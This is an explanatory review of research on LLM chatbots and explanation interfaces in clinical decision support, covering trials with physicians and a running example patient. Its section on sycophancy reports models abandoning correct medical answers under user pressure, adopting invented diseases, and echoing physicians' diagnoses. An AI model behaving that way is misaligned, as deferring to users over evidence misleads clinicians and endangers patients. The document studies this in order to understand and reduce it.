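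Samimi and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their system sends questions that resemble TalkToModel's examples to its trained parser. It sends all other questions to Claude Haiku, a general-purpose LLM, along with the patient's values and whatever is on the screen. This lets it answer many questions that the parser can't handle. But if Mrs Ellis's doctor asked such a system whether calf pain matters, the LLM could give a sound medical answer about clots even though the predictive model doesn't use calf pain. Both kinds of answer appear in the same chat panel, so the doctor could easily mistake general medical information for a description of the model.

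### The same explanations in a chat and on a dashboard

The largest matched comparison did not involve clinicians. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (XAI means explainable AI), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 adults recruited through Prolific to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants read 11 facts about each applicant and made a decision, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. The AI was right 70% of the time.

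One group saw only the advice. The other four could also open the same five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values and a tool for changing the applicant's details. One of these groups used a dashboard, and another used a chat in which they chose questions from buttons and menus. A third used a version of that chat that referred back to the reasons they had given for their first decision. The last group typed freely in a chat run by GPT-4, which selected an explanation and put it into words.

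| | Advice only | Dashboard | Button chat | Button chat using participant's reasons | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
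| Average time for the whole study | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 45 min | 62 min |

The paper's tests barely support its abstract's claim that conversation led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. The button chats scored slightly higher than the dashboard on some questionnaires, but none of the differences was statistically significant. On one trust scale, which covers how understandable and predictable the system seems, people with a dashboard or a button chat scored higher than people with advice alone. He and colleagues also tested understanding by comparing the three facts each person considered most important with the model's SHAP ranking. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse on this test than the other three explanation groups.

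The effect on reliance is much clearer. In every group with explanations, people were less likely to stick with a right answer when the AI was wrong. The button chats did not differ significantly from the dashboard, but the GPT-4 chat was significantly worse. So the conversational format itself did little harm, and the extra harm came with the most fluent and flexible version. The GPT-4 result needs some caution because that group was a follow-up outside the preregistered plan. Each person also received only three pieces of wrong advice, so the fourth row of the table rests on few decisions per person. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and on average people did worse than the AI would have done alone.

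### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that you understand how something works in more detail than you do. Psychologists first demonstrated it by asking people to rate how well they understood everyday objects such as a zip. After trying to write out how the object works, people lowered their ratings. A doctor who has asked four questions about the 30% and received four clear answers may feel that she understands the model, yet be unable to say which patients it tends to get wrong.

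The loan experiment offers some support for this. People who reported more understanding, found the explanations more useful or trusted the system more also tended to over-rely on it. But the researchers never asked participants to explain the model and then rate themselves again, which is how psychologists usually measure the illusion. It also doesn't fit well that the GPT-4 group relied most heavily on wrong advice but reported slightly, though not significantly, lower trust than the other explanation groups. The over-reliance may also have simpler causes. The explanations were all about the AI's answer, so people spent most of their extra time considering one side. The GPT-4 group also spent an hour on ten small decisions, and tired people may simply defer.

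A conversational system could check for the illusion by asking the doctor to guess what Mrs Ellis's risk would be with a pulse of 80 before showing the answer. If the guess was far off, the doctor would learn that she doesn't yet know how the model behaves. Busy doctors might not put up with this.

### Does chat help people find a model's mistakes?

Understanding a model should help people notice its errors. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 42 people whose jobs involved business decisions. They predicted hourly bike rentals using a model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data. The model made some implausible forecasts, such as higher demand in strong winds. Everyone had the same dashboard, which showed how each factor affected the prediction. Half could also question an LLM about it,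 and the other half had a fixed page of questions and answers.

Participants practised on 16 cases and saw the right answer after each. They then predicted new cases without either form of help, so the researchers measured what people had learned rather than how well they could look things up.

| | Chat | Fixed questions and answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error (rentals) | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 (the model alone) |
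| Correct answers about how the model works | 50% | 47% | 20% (guessing) |
| Correct answers about where it goes wrong | 34% | 31% | 17% (guessing) |

None of the differences between chat and fixed answers was significant. Kruschel and colleagues call these results preliminary but do not expect a much larger sample to change them substantially. That seems too confident, because the published statistics are compatible with chat lowering the average error by about 10 rentals or raising it by about 15, and participants' whole advantage over the model was only about 21. Still, the experiment makes a large benefit from chat unlikely, at least for this task.

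Participants made only modest use of either form of help, although they spent an average of 74 minutes on the study and could earn a bonus for accuracy. A doctor on a night shift will probably ask even fewer questions.

### Studies with health professionals

Barbu and colleagues ran the closest medical comparison, using the same heart disease model and the same explanation methods in a chat and on a dashboard. The evidence is weak because only five people provided usable answers. They included a radiotherapist, a final-year medical student and students of public health and physiotherapy. The researchers recruited ten people but discarded half the questionnaires because of signs of AI assistance or other misconduct.

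With either interface, all five could find a patient's prediction and see how it changed when they altered one input, so both worked for a question like the one about Mrs Ellis without her operation. When asked which input contributed most to one patient's prediction, four of the five answered correctly with the chat. All five answered incorrectly with the dashboard, naming the input that mattered most across patients, because the two charts were next to each other and it was unclear which one applied. For Mrs Ellis, they might name age, if it is the model's strongest predictor overall, when her own risk comes mainly from the operation.

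The chat caused a different confusion. When asked which model made the predictions, one participant named Gemini, the LLM that ran the conversation. The predictions came from a decision tree, a simple model that asks a fixed series of questions about the patient. Someone who makes this mistake might trust the 30% because Gemini writes well, or distrust it because Gemini once got a drug dose wrong, though neither is relevant to the decision tree's accuracy.

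Participants rated the chat higher for ease of use, clarity and understanding, typically by two points on a five-point scale. Typical ratings for trust and likely future use were the same for both interfaces. The participant with the most clinical experience rated the two equally on every measure.

Samimi and colleagues studied a larger group of 30 health professionals, including 23 nurses and two physicians, who used a diabetes risk model with charts and a chat side by side. Twenty-nine of the 30 said the chat made the explanations easier to understand. Average ratings for understanding rose from 3.77 out of 5 in the first task to 4.05 in the last, which focused on the chat. But no group worked without the chat, and practice alone might have raised the ratings. The researchers also excluded people who asked far fewer questions than the rest, so the results leave out people who didn't like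 using the chat.

Their study also includes an explanation that reassured people more than it should have. For each important input, the system displayed an "AI-observed range", the middle half of the values among patients with the same prediction, beside the range from the medical literature. The overlap between the two increased trust in the AI for 17 of the 30 participants. But the researchers had tried a wider range first and settled on the middle half partly because it matched the medical ranges well. The overlap was therefore weak evidence that the model was sound, and users could have discovered this only by asking how the range was chosen.

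GutGPT comes closest to Mrs Ellis's situation because it concerns an emergency, bleeding in the upper gut. One of the first decisions is whether the patient can safely go home. GutGPT is an LLM that answers questions about a risk model and clinical guidelines for this bleeding. *Human-Algorithmic Interaction Using a Large Language Model-Augmented Artificial Intelligence Clinical Decision Support* (Rajashekar, Shin and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which physicians and medical students treated simulated patients using the risk model, with or without the LLM. The LLM made the system easier to use, and answers with citations increased trust. Some of the benefit may have come from the guideline content rather than the conversation.

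In interviews, participants described the system as a team member and said they used it to confirm their first impressions and to help with borderline cases. A hospital would want the help with borderline cases, but the confirmation is more worrying, because a doctor who has anchored on pneumonia can easily ask a question whose answer supports that diagnosis. Ease of use and trust don't show whether the teams sent the right patients home.

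Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, asked 16 specialists in cardiac rehabilitation and exercise to review a year of synthetic data on activity, sleep and blood pressure for people at risk of heart disease. The specialists used charts alone and charts with AI summaries, then tried a chat that could analyse the data and draw new charts. Many read the summary first and used the charts to check it. One said that, with the chat, they would consider not reviewing the raw data. Another noticed that a summary had assigned a patient a stage of high blood pressure even though the readings were below the cut-off.

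The researchers later regenerated the summaries and found that the averages in them were within about 4% of the true values. So the error the specialist caught was in how the AI interpreted the numbers, and only someone who looked at the readings could have caught it. The summaries did not significantly reduce workload, although 15 of the 16 specialists found them valuable.

### What five, 16 or 30 people can show

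A small study can show that a problem exists but provides little evidence of how common it is. One person mistaking Gemini for the prediction model is enough to prove that the mistake is possible, and a developer can fix the label the same day. But one case among five participants is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

Small studies are also bad at showing that a problem is absent. Suppose a chat misleads one user in ten. The chance of missing this is 59% in a study of five people, 19% in a study of 16 and 4% in a study of 30. These figures hold only if researchers recognise the problem when it occurs, which they may not if they only ask people how they liked the system.

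Detecting differences in diagnostic accuracy requires far larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 78% to 83%, researchers would need nearly 1,000 independent decisions in each group. None of these medical studies was designed to detect such a difference, and most are presented as exploratory. A hospital can use them to decide what to fix in a prototype, but not to determine whether patients would be better off.

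### Alternatives to a chat box

Rahdari and colleagues question whether chat suits clinicians' work. In the first phase of their study, seven of the 12 clinicians used an LLM however they liked. They readily typed in details about the patient, but tended to scan the reply for one fact that confirmed what they thought and move on.

In the second phase, the researchers changed how the other five clinicians started the conversation. On some tasks, the clinicians first wrote a referral note to a specialist, then gave it to the LLM as the prompt. For Mrs Ellis, the note might read: "61, three weeks after a knee replacement, breathless, pulse 112, oxygen 91%. The triage nurse suspects a chest infection. Could this be a clot?" These clinicians engaged more deeply with the replies than those in the first phase. Writing a referral note makes a doctor set out the case and say what she is unsure about,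 which may help her before any software reads it. Testing this would require a group that writes the note and gets no reply. The second phase combined the note with the specialist role, closer guidance and different clinicians, so any of these could explain the deeper engagement.

The researchers also turned the first group's comments into 14 screen designs, some with numbers and some without, some interactive and some static. Diagrams of the AI's reasoning let clinicians inspect, compare and criticise it more easily than text did, especially when the layout resembled their own reasoning. They disliked screens hidden behind other screens and found voice interaction distracting. Rahdari and colleagues suggest combining formats, for example using speech to enter information and a visual display to examine the reasoning. The clinicians reviewed the designs in a guided walkthrough, so the study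 shows their preferences but not whether the designs would improve their decisions.

The clinicians also disliked the language of probability, but acting on that preference could do harm. If a designer replaced "30%" with "high risk", the doctor would no longer see that, by the model's estimate, Mrs Ellis probably has no embolism.

### What each form makes easy to see and easy to miss

A chat makes it easy for a doctor to see the answer to a specific question about a specific patient, but also to miss anything she didn't ask about. She can in principle find out about the missing input for calf pain, the model's record with similar patients and the cough that counts against a clot, but only if she thinks to ask. Earlier answers also scroll out of sight, and two of the three people whom Barbu and colleagues interviewed wanted a record of their previous questions.

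A dashboard shows the cough and the operation in the same chart, even if no one asks about them. The doctor can compare several facts at once and return to them later. But she may not see which chart applies to her patient, or whether the dashboard has the answer. Two of the five participants could not find a description of the data behind the heart model.

All three of Barbu and colleagues' interviewees, who had tried both a dashboard and a chat, wanted them together. Samimi and colleagues moved from a mainly conversational prototype to a dashboard with a chat beside it after two nurses reviewed the first version. In the bike rental experiment, however, adding an LLM to a dashboard taught people no more than adding a page of fixed answers, which is a reason not to expect much from the chat. A hospital that already has a clear dashboard could reasonably start with the page, which is cheaper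 and can't show the wrong patient's data. If it does add a chat, the patient's name, her risk chart, the prediction model's name and a list of what the model leaves out should stay on the screen throughout. Mrs Ellis's doctor could then see without asking that the 30% doesn't account for calf pain, and examine her leg.

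## Physicians working with a chatbot

In the first major trial of physicians working through whole cases with a general-purpose LLM, the chatbot scored well on its own, but physicians who could use it did hardly better than those who couldn't. Researchers have been trying to explain this result ever since.

### The 2024 trial

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes. Half had their usual reference sources, and the other half could also use the commercial version of GPT-4 from late 2023. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). When the researchers gave the cases directly to GPT-4, its median score was 92%, an adjusted 16 points higher than that of the physicians without GPT-4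 (2 to 30).

The cases came from real patients in a 1994 study and had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have memorised them. The researchers also replaced some telltale terms with plain descriptions, changing "livedo reticularis", for example, to a purple, red, lacy rash. Monick and Zhang's experiment suggests that plain descriptions make a disease harder for doctors to recognise, but they may hinder an LLM less.

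Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have been poor at prompting, or writing requests that get good answers from an LLM. The researchers had refined their own prompt and pasted in each complete case with its questions, whereas the physicians had no training in prompting and could type whatever they liked. If prompting skill was the problem, regular users should have gained more from GPT-4, and the estimates are consistent with that. Physicians who used LLMs more than once a month scored 5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it (−7 to 16), while the others scored half a point lower (−8 to 7). But the intervals are so wide that there may be no real difference between the groups.

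The physicians may also have read the right answer and rejected it because it conflicted with their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists this explanation along with poor prompting and anchoring, and notes that the trial tested none of them. The saved chat transcripts would show how often GPT-4 named the right disease to a physician who then chose another.

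The scoring probably explains part of the gap between GPT-4 and the physicians. For each case, participants listed three diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Of the 19 points, 12 were for the findings and only 2 were for the final diagnosis. An LLM can easily complete every part of this answer, while a physician with five more cases to finish may write down only the finding that decided the diagnosis. On the final diagnosis alone, physicians with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right (0.9 to 4.0). That difference was not statistically significant either, but a useful benefit remains possible, and the total score would mostly hide it.

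Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because physicians could have copied GPT-4's thorough answers into the grid. Perhaps many of them never got such answers, because they asked only narrow questions, as the clinicians in Rahdari and colleagues' study mostly did.

### Management decisions and changes of mind

Much of the same team then tested decisions about what to do next, such as whether to biopsy a lung nodule found by chance in a patient who might not come back for follow-up. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians worked through five cases that unfolded in stages. They scored 43.0% with GPT-4 and 35.7% without it, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%.

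A good doctor could score this low, because the rubric gave points for every answer that an expert panel considered reasonable, as Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, an earlier version of the article. Graders did not deduct points for wrong answers, which favours people who write more. Adjusting for answer length reduced the benefit of GPT-4 to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7). This adjustment may be too harsh, since an answer can be longer because it contains more good ideas. Graders also rated each response's potential for harm, and the share that could cause severe harm was almost the same with GPT-4 (7.7%) as without it (7.5%).

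*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) warns against concluding from the two trials that chatbots help with management but not with diagnosis, because the trials also differed in the information given, the scoring and how physicians used the chatbot. GPT-4 did help with diagnosis in the management trial, where it raised physicians' scores on the diagnostic questions by 12.1 points (3.1 to 21.0), about twice the gain on the management questions.

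Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Stanford University's *Study suggests physicians make better decisions with help of AI chatbots* leaves open whether the chatbot gave them new ideas or just made them think longer. The extra time seems to explain little of the gain, which was still 5.4 points after adjusting for it. The researchers propose a better test that would add a group of physicians who pause and reconsider without an LLM.

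Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) examined changes of mind more directly in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*. They showed 50 physicians a video of an actor playing a patient who had felt oddly tired and breathless after a walk. Half saw a white man and half a Black woman. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions and could change each answer after getting advice from GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman.

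For the first two questions, the physicians read advice that the researchers had written in advance and could not reply to it. For the last two, they could chat freely. Many of the gains came on the first question, where only 12% had initially made the correct choice to give aspirin and send the patient to an emergency department. The prewritten advice was therefore enough to change physicians' minds. But the first question also left the most room for improvement, so this doesn't show that conversation is less effective.

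The experiment had no group that reconsidered without AI, so some of the gain may have come from a second look. The prepared advice was also correct, so the experiment does not show how the physicians would have handled bad advice. When the researchers tried the same case on a newer version of ChatGPT, from May 2024, it sometimes recommended a stress test within two to three days instead, the same mistake 62% of the physicians had initially made.

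### A newer model on the same cases

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave the cases from the diagnostic and management trials to o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. They compared its scores with those already collected from physicians and GPT-4.

| Median score | Diagnostic cases | Management cases |
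|---|---|---|
| o1-preview alone | 97% | 89% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 42% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| Physicians with usual sources | 74% | 34% |

GPT-4 had left little room for improvement on the diagnostic cases, and o1-preview's lead over the unaided physicians was based on only six o1-preview answers and was not quite statistically significant (20.2 points, −0.4 to 40.9). The improvement on the management cases is far larger and statistically clear. But if the graders again deducted nothing for wrong answers, a model that writes long, comprehensive plans would have an advantage, so o1-preview's score of 89% doesn't mean that its plans were twice as good as GPT-4's.

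The most realistic part of the study used the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. The full o1 model and two experienced physicians each suggested diagnoses at three points, and two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. Using the information available at triage, o1 gave the right or a very close diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for the physicians. By admission, when much more was known, o1 reached 82% and the physicians 79% and 70%. The model's advantage was largest at triage, the stage Mrs Ellis has reached, when a wrong initial diagnosis can still determine which tests she gets.

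This comparison used only text. A doctor at the bedside can also see how hard Mrs Ellis is breathing, which the triage record may not describe well. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency doctors are often less concerned with naming the disease than with deciding who needs treatment now and who can go home. On a set of teaching cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), the preprint, had a bolder title than the published version, which dropped the word "Superhuman".

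Nobody in the study worked with o1, so the scores don't measure how much it would help a doctor. In the 2024 trial, GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, but using it raised the physicians' median by only 2 points. As models improve, more of the possible benefit depends on how doctors use them.

### A chatbot that compares two opinions

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to improve the collaboration without changing the underlying model. They wrote long instructions for GPT-4 that made it give its own assessment of a case, with five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps. It then produced a table comparing its diagnoses with the physician's, showing who had suggested each one and the points for and against it, and invited the physician to discuss the case.

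Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, used the system in December 2024 and January 2025. The vignettes and scoring were the same as in the 2024 diagnostic trial. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted in the case and read the AI's assessment before giving their own. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians wrote their answers using ordinary reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could keep or revise those answers.

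The average score was 85% in the AI-first group and 82% in the AI-second group, compared with 75% for physicians using only conventional resources. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant (3.0 points in favour of AI-first, −1.7 to 7.6). Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller but useful one. The AI alone averaged 87%.

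The 75% was the AI-second group's average before they saw the AI's assessment, not the average of a separate control group. Their improvement to 82% therefore includes whatever they would have gained by rereading their answers. Physicians who know help is coming may also try less hard the first time, which would exaggerate the gain. Reduced effort probably had little effect here, because the 75% is very close to the 74% for unaided physicians in 2024.

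The final diagnosis and next steps, which the researchers call clinically actionable decisions, make up 4 of the 19 points. On these, the AI-second group improved by 14.9 percentage points after seeing the AI (6.0 to 23). Their scores rose in 52 cases, stayed the same in 83 and fell in 12, or about 8%. The gains were larger than the losses. In eight cases the score rose from zero to the full four points, while 11 of the 12 declines were by a single point. Even a one-point loss could matter to a patient, because it can be the difference between the best diagnosis and a merely plausible one. The scores don't show whether the AI gave bad advice in those 12 cases or the physicians misused good advice.

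The AI-first group did better still on the actionable decisions, by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16). This is the trial's best evidence that order matters, but it is fairly weak. It was one of several secondary results, and the researchers used a simple test that did not account for each physician contributing several cases, so the interval is probably too narrow.

### Did the conversation help?

The design centred on conversation, but many physicians barely conversed with the AI. In the AI-second group, 14 of 43 wrote nothing beyond the required case and answers, though all 14 changed their answers after reading the AI's output. In the AI-first group, 3 of 27 wrote nothing beyond what was required.

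So the AI could influence physicians without a conversation, though the changes they made to their answers weren't necessarily improvements. Chatting may still have helped those who did it, but the published results can't show this because the physicians chose whether to chat. Those who did may have been more careful, or more confused by the case.

Even the comparison table may not have been essential. GPT-4 failed to display it in 10% of the AI-second cases, despite its instructions. To find out what each part of the system adds, researchers would need to randomly assign physicians to reread their answers without AI, read the AI's list alone, read the list and the table, or use the full system with chat. The first group would show how much rereading alone helps, and comparing the groups would show the effects of the list, the table, and the chat.

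Everett and colleagues argue that their physicians gained from AI, when those in the 2024 trial didn't, because the system was tailored for collaboration rather than because the model was better. Their main evidence is that GPT-4's median score on its own was about the same in both trials (92% in the first and 89.5% in the second). This makes a large improvement in the model unlikely, at least on these cases. But the prompts and graders were different, and a model can become easier to work with without scoring higher on its own. OpenAI changed GPT-4 several times without saying how. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* (2026) found that GPT-4's answers to practice questions for the UK medical licensing exam improved significantly over 18 months.

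The physicians in the newer trial were also more likely to use an LLM every week (39%, compared with 16% in the 2024 trial). People who use chatbots regularly may be quicker to notice what is useful in an answer and where it is weak.

Another possible explanation is simpler: the newer trial required physicians to paste in the whole case, while the earlier one let them ask whatever they wanted. Physicians in the newer trial therefore received a full differential diagnosis whether or not they thought they needed one. If this made the difference, a hospital could get most of the benefit from a button that sends the record to the model, without teaching anyone to converse with it. None of the trials so far has tested this.

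### Anchoring in both directions

If the AI answers first, the physician may anchor on its answer. Xu and colleagues saw signs of this in dermatology, where more primary care physicians deferred to the AI when it answered first. In Everett and colleagues' trial, anchoring could have raised the AI-first group's average score, since the AI was usually right. Separate scores for the cases the AI got wrong aren't reported, so how much anchoring lowered scores on those cases is unknown.

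If the physician answers first, the AI may anchor on her answer. Everett and colleagues noticed this in the transcripts and checked it in 58 randomly selected cases, 29 from each group, based on two of the vignettes. They counted complete overlap when all three of a physician's initial diagnoses appeared somewhere in the AI's supposedly independent list. They used another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether two phrases meant the same thing. For the AI-first cases, where the AI had seen no physician's answers, they compared its list with the initial answers of physicians in the other group.

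Overlap was complete in 48% of the AI-second cases (14 of 29) and 3% of the AI-first cases (1 of 29). For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The researchers carried out this check only after seeing the transcripts, and there were only two vignettes, but the difference in complete overlap is hard to attribute to chance.

The AI had instructions to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but these could not guarantee an independent analysis because the answers were already in the LLM's input. Some physicians in the AI-second group broke the rules by pasting in only the vignette, and they probably got a more independent opinion than those who followed the rules.

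A model's list of diagnoses can reasonably overlap with the physician's, since the physician's may be good ones. But a list of five that repeats all three of the physician's diagnoses has room for only two new ones. As an invented example, suppose physicians' lists leave out the right disease in 30 of 100 cases. If a model that sees only the case names the disease in 80% of those 30, 6 patients still have a disease that neither list includes. If reading the physician's list lowers the model's rate to 50%, that number rises to 15. An AI second opinion can therefore lose much of its value even if the model's answers still look reasonable.

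A model's agreement is also weaker evidence when the model already has the doctor's answer, though the agreement looks the same on the screen. Mrs Ellis's doctor might think there is a 50% chance of pneumonia. An independent model might put pneumonia first 80% of the time when it is the right diagnosis and 20% of the time when it isn't. Its agreement would multiply the odds of pneumonia by 4, raising the probability to 80%. A model that has the doctor's answer and tends to repeat it might agree 90% of the time when she is right and 60% of the time when she is wrong. Its agreement would multiply the odds by only 1.5, so it should raise the probability to just 60%.

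### Sycophancy under pressure

Everett and colleagues connect the AI's anchoring to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. One likely cause is a common training method that rewards a model for the kinds of replies people rate highly, since people tend to like being agreed with.

In Everett and colleagues' trial, the physicians had only to state an opinion. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, tested what happens when a user pushes. They took 800 medical exam and research questions that three leading models had all answered correctly, put them to nine models, and then had a simulated user challenge each right answer over three turns without offering any new evidence. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had abandoned this share of its right answers by the third turn:

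| What the simulated user did | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| Asked the model to check its answer | 16% |
| Claimed that a wrong answer was safer for the patient | 58% |
| Gave a plausible but false physiological argument | 63% |
| Disagreed as a senior doctor | 96% |

The 16% in the first row probably reflects general instability rather than sycophancy, since the user had not suggested another answer. But the jump from 16% to 96% is too large for instability to explain. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) avoids confusing instability with sycophancy by counting an answer as sycophantic only if the model adopts the particular wrong diagnosis in the prompt.

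Medical knowledge did not reliably keep the models from giving in to pressure. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most accurate before the pressure but gave up many of their correct answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 kept most of theirs. Across the nine models, the share of correct answers kept through all three turns ranged from under 2% to 92%. A small version of Qwen3 resisted better than a larger one. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), however, cites other research in which larger models were more resistant, although models trained to reason sometimes constructed justifications for the user's false belief.

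The ranking of models also depends on the test. In *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025), a follow-up message suggesting a wrong answer reduced accuracy by 46.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 18.3% for MedGemma 27B, a medical model, but by only 3.5% for the GPT models. GPT-4o was much more vulnerable to pressure in Xiao and colleagues' test, so a hospital that saw only one of these results could misjudge GPT models. The tests used different GPT versions, and a single suggestion is much milder than three rounds of argument.

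Both tests were artificial. The questions came from exams and research papers, the users followed scripts, and few doctors would repeatedly argue with a chatbot without offering evidence. But a doctor who has anchored on pneumonia may unintentionally apply some of the same pressure. In the chest pain study, one physician told ChatGPT that they believed a drug was unsuitable, gave a reason, and asked, "is this correct?" A model that tends to agree will answer yes more often than it should. Asking whether the drug is suitable, without giving an opinion, would be a fairer test.

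A model should sometimes change its answer when a physician corrects it. One physician in Everett and colleagues' trial noticed that the system had wrongly described a patient as having a fever. The temperature in the vignette was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold of 38°C, and the system corrected its mistake. A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on Xiao and colleagues' main test but would have left this mistake uncorrected. Mrs Ellis's temperature of 37.9°C could easily lead to the same mistake.

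Xiao and colleagues tried two remedies: a standing instruction to put evidence ahead of agreement, and extra training on examples of well-reasoned resistance. The training nearly eliminated the changes of answer. They also tested separately whether models would still correct a wrong answer when given good evidence. Anyone buying a system that its developer describes as resistant to sycophancy should ask for the results of both tests.

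### Do models get worse as a conversation goes on?

*Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* describes conversations over several turns as the main unsolved weakness of medical LLMs. Small changes to the wording of a single question lowered accuracy by 5.5% on average. Misleading follow-ups lowered it much more for most models.

But the length of a conversation may matter less than its content. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026), six models diagnosed 1,273 exam cases, either from a single complete description or by talking to a simulated patient. Conversation alone changed accuracy by 6 percentage points or less. Accuracy fell markedly only when the simulated patient expressed biased beliefs. In one example from *The Patient Is Always Right?*, a simulated patient brought up "Vorliera syndrome", a disease the researchers had invented.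 Gemma-3-27B, which had ranked the right diagnosis first, replaced it with the invented disease within one turn.

Those users were simulated patients. A doctor's mistaken belief would usually be more plausible than an invented disease, so it could be harder for a model to reject. A long conversation also gives a wrong idea more chances to come up. If Mrs Ellis's doctor spends ten messages discussing which antibiotic to give, nearly everything in the conversation will be about pneumonia. To ask whether it could be something else, the doctor would do better to open a new chat and enter only the findings. Everett and colleagues told their physicians to start a new conversation for each case, which at least prevents one patient's details from affecting the next.

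### Keeping the first opinions independent

Neither order in Everett and colleagues' trial reliably produced two independent opinions. The AI-first physicians had read the AI's answer before giving their own, and the AI-second system had usually processed the physician's answer before giving its own. Software could fix this without relying on the model to follow instructions. The doctor would enter her diagnoses, and the software would store them and send only the case to the model. After showing her both lists, it would send them to the model for comparison.

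For the last step, Everett and colleagues drew on programs from 1983 that critiqued a doctor's plan instead of producing their own. The model needs to see the doctor's opinion to critique it, but should give its own opinion first.

This design would take more of the doctor's time. In the trial, physicians who followed the AI-second instructions spent about a minute and a half longer on each case than the AI-first group. That may not be worthwhile for a simple case, but when a breathless patient has several possible diagnoses, it is worth spending 90 seconds to find out that the model has thought of something the doctor hasn't. The trials described here did not test how physicians respond to independent opinions produced this way, including whether they would act on a disagreement.

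Hiding the doctor's diagnosis from the chatbot may also not be enough outside an experiment. The physicians in these trials pasted in a vignette somebody else had written, so their theory could not affect how the case was described. On a ward, the doctor may have to describe the case herself, and her description could reveal what she suspects. To avoid this, the software could take the observations, test results and recent operations directly from the record and leave out suggested diagnoses, such as a triage nurse's note of "chest infection?"

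## Assistants that talk with patients or listen to consultations

Some assistants collect the facts of a case without relying on the doctor to type them in. One kind listens while the doctor and patient talk, and prompts the doctor during the consultation. Another interviews the patient beforehand and gives the doctor a report. Both avoid a slanted written description, but what the doctor sees on the screen can still leave out facts from the conversation.

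### What reaches the doctor

If an assistant listens to Mrs Ellis's consultation, speech recognition software transcribes it, and an LLM uses the transcript to keep updating a list of possible diagnoses and suggested questions. The doctor sees the list while she can still act on it. But the LLM receives only what someone says aloud, so it can't take into account a swollen calf or laboured breathing unless someone mentions it. If the doctor suspects pneumonia and asks only about the cough, the transcript may leave out facts that suggest another diagnosis. A prompt such as "Any recent operations?" could fix this if the doctor sees it.

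An assistant that interviews Mrs Ellis chooses its own questions, so the doctor's theory about what is wrong with her can't narrow them. The doctor gets a summary before meeting her, but facts can be lost at more points. Mrs Ellis may not think to mention something, her typed answers don't show that she is short of breath, and the summary leaves out most of the conversation. The doctor may then skim the summary or never open it.

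### A listening assistant in simulated consultations

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested a listening assistant with 13 family physicians from Madrid. Each physician held 20 spoken consultations with a patient played by GPT-4o. The researchers chose difficult cases. The simulated patient answered only what the physician asked, and could give examination findings and the results of simple bedside tests, but no scans or laboratory results.

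A computer randomly assigned each consultation to take place with or without the assistant. The assistant showed the physician a changing list of possible diagnoses with short reasons, and suggested questions to ask and examinations to perform. It used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both 2024 models, which drew on more than 1,000 clinical guidelines. The assistant received the conversation but not the case description behind it.

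At the end, the physician submitted up to three diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, these included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The correct diagnosis was listed first in 57.0% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, but this difference was not statistically significant. Scoring the top three probably favours the assistant, because physicians could add its suggestions as second or third answers without penalty, whereas in a real clinic an extra diagnosis can lead to extra tests.

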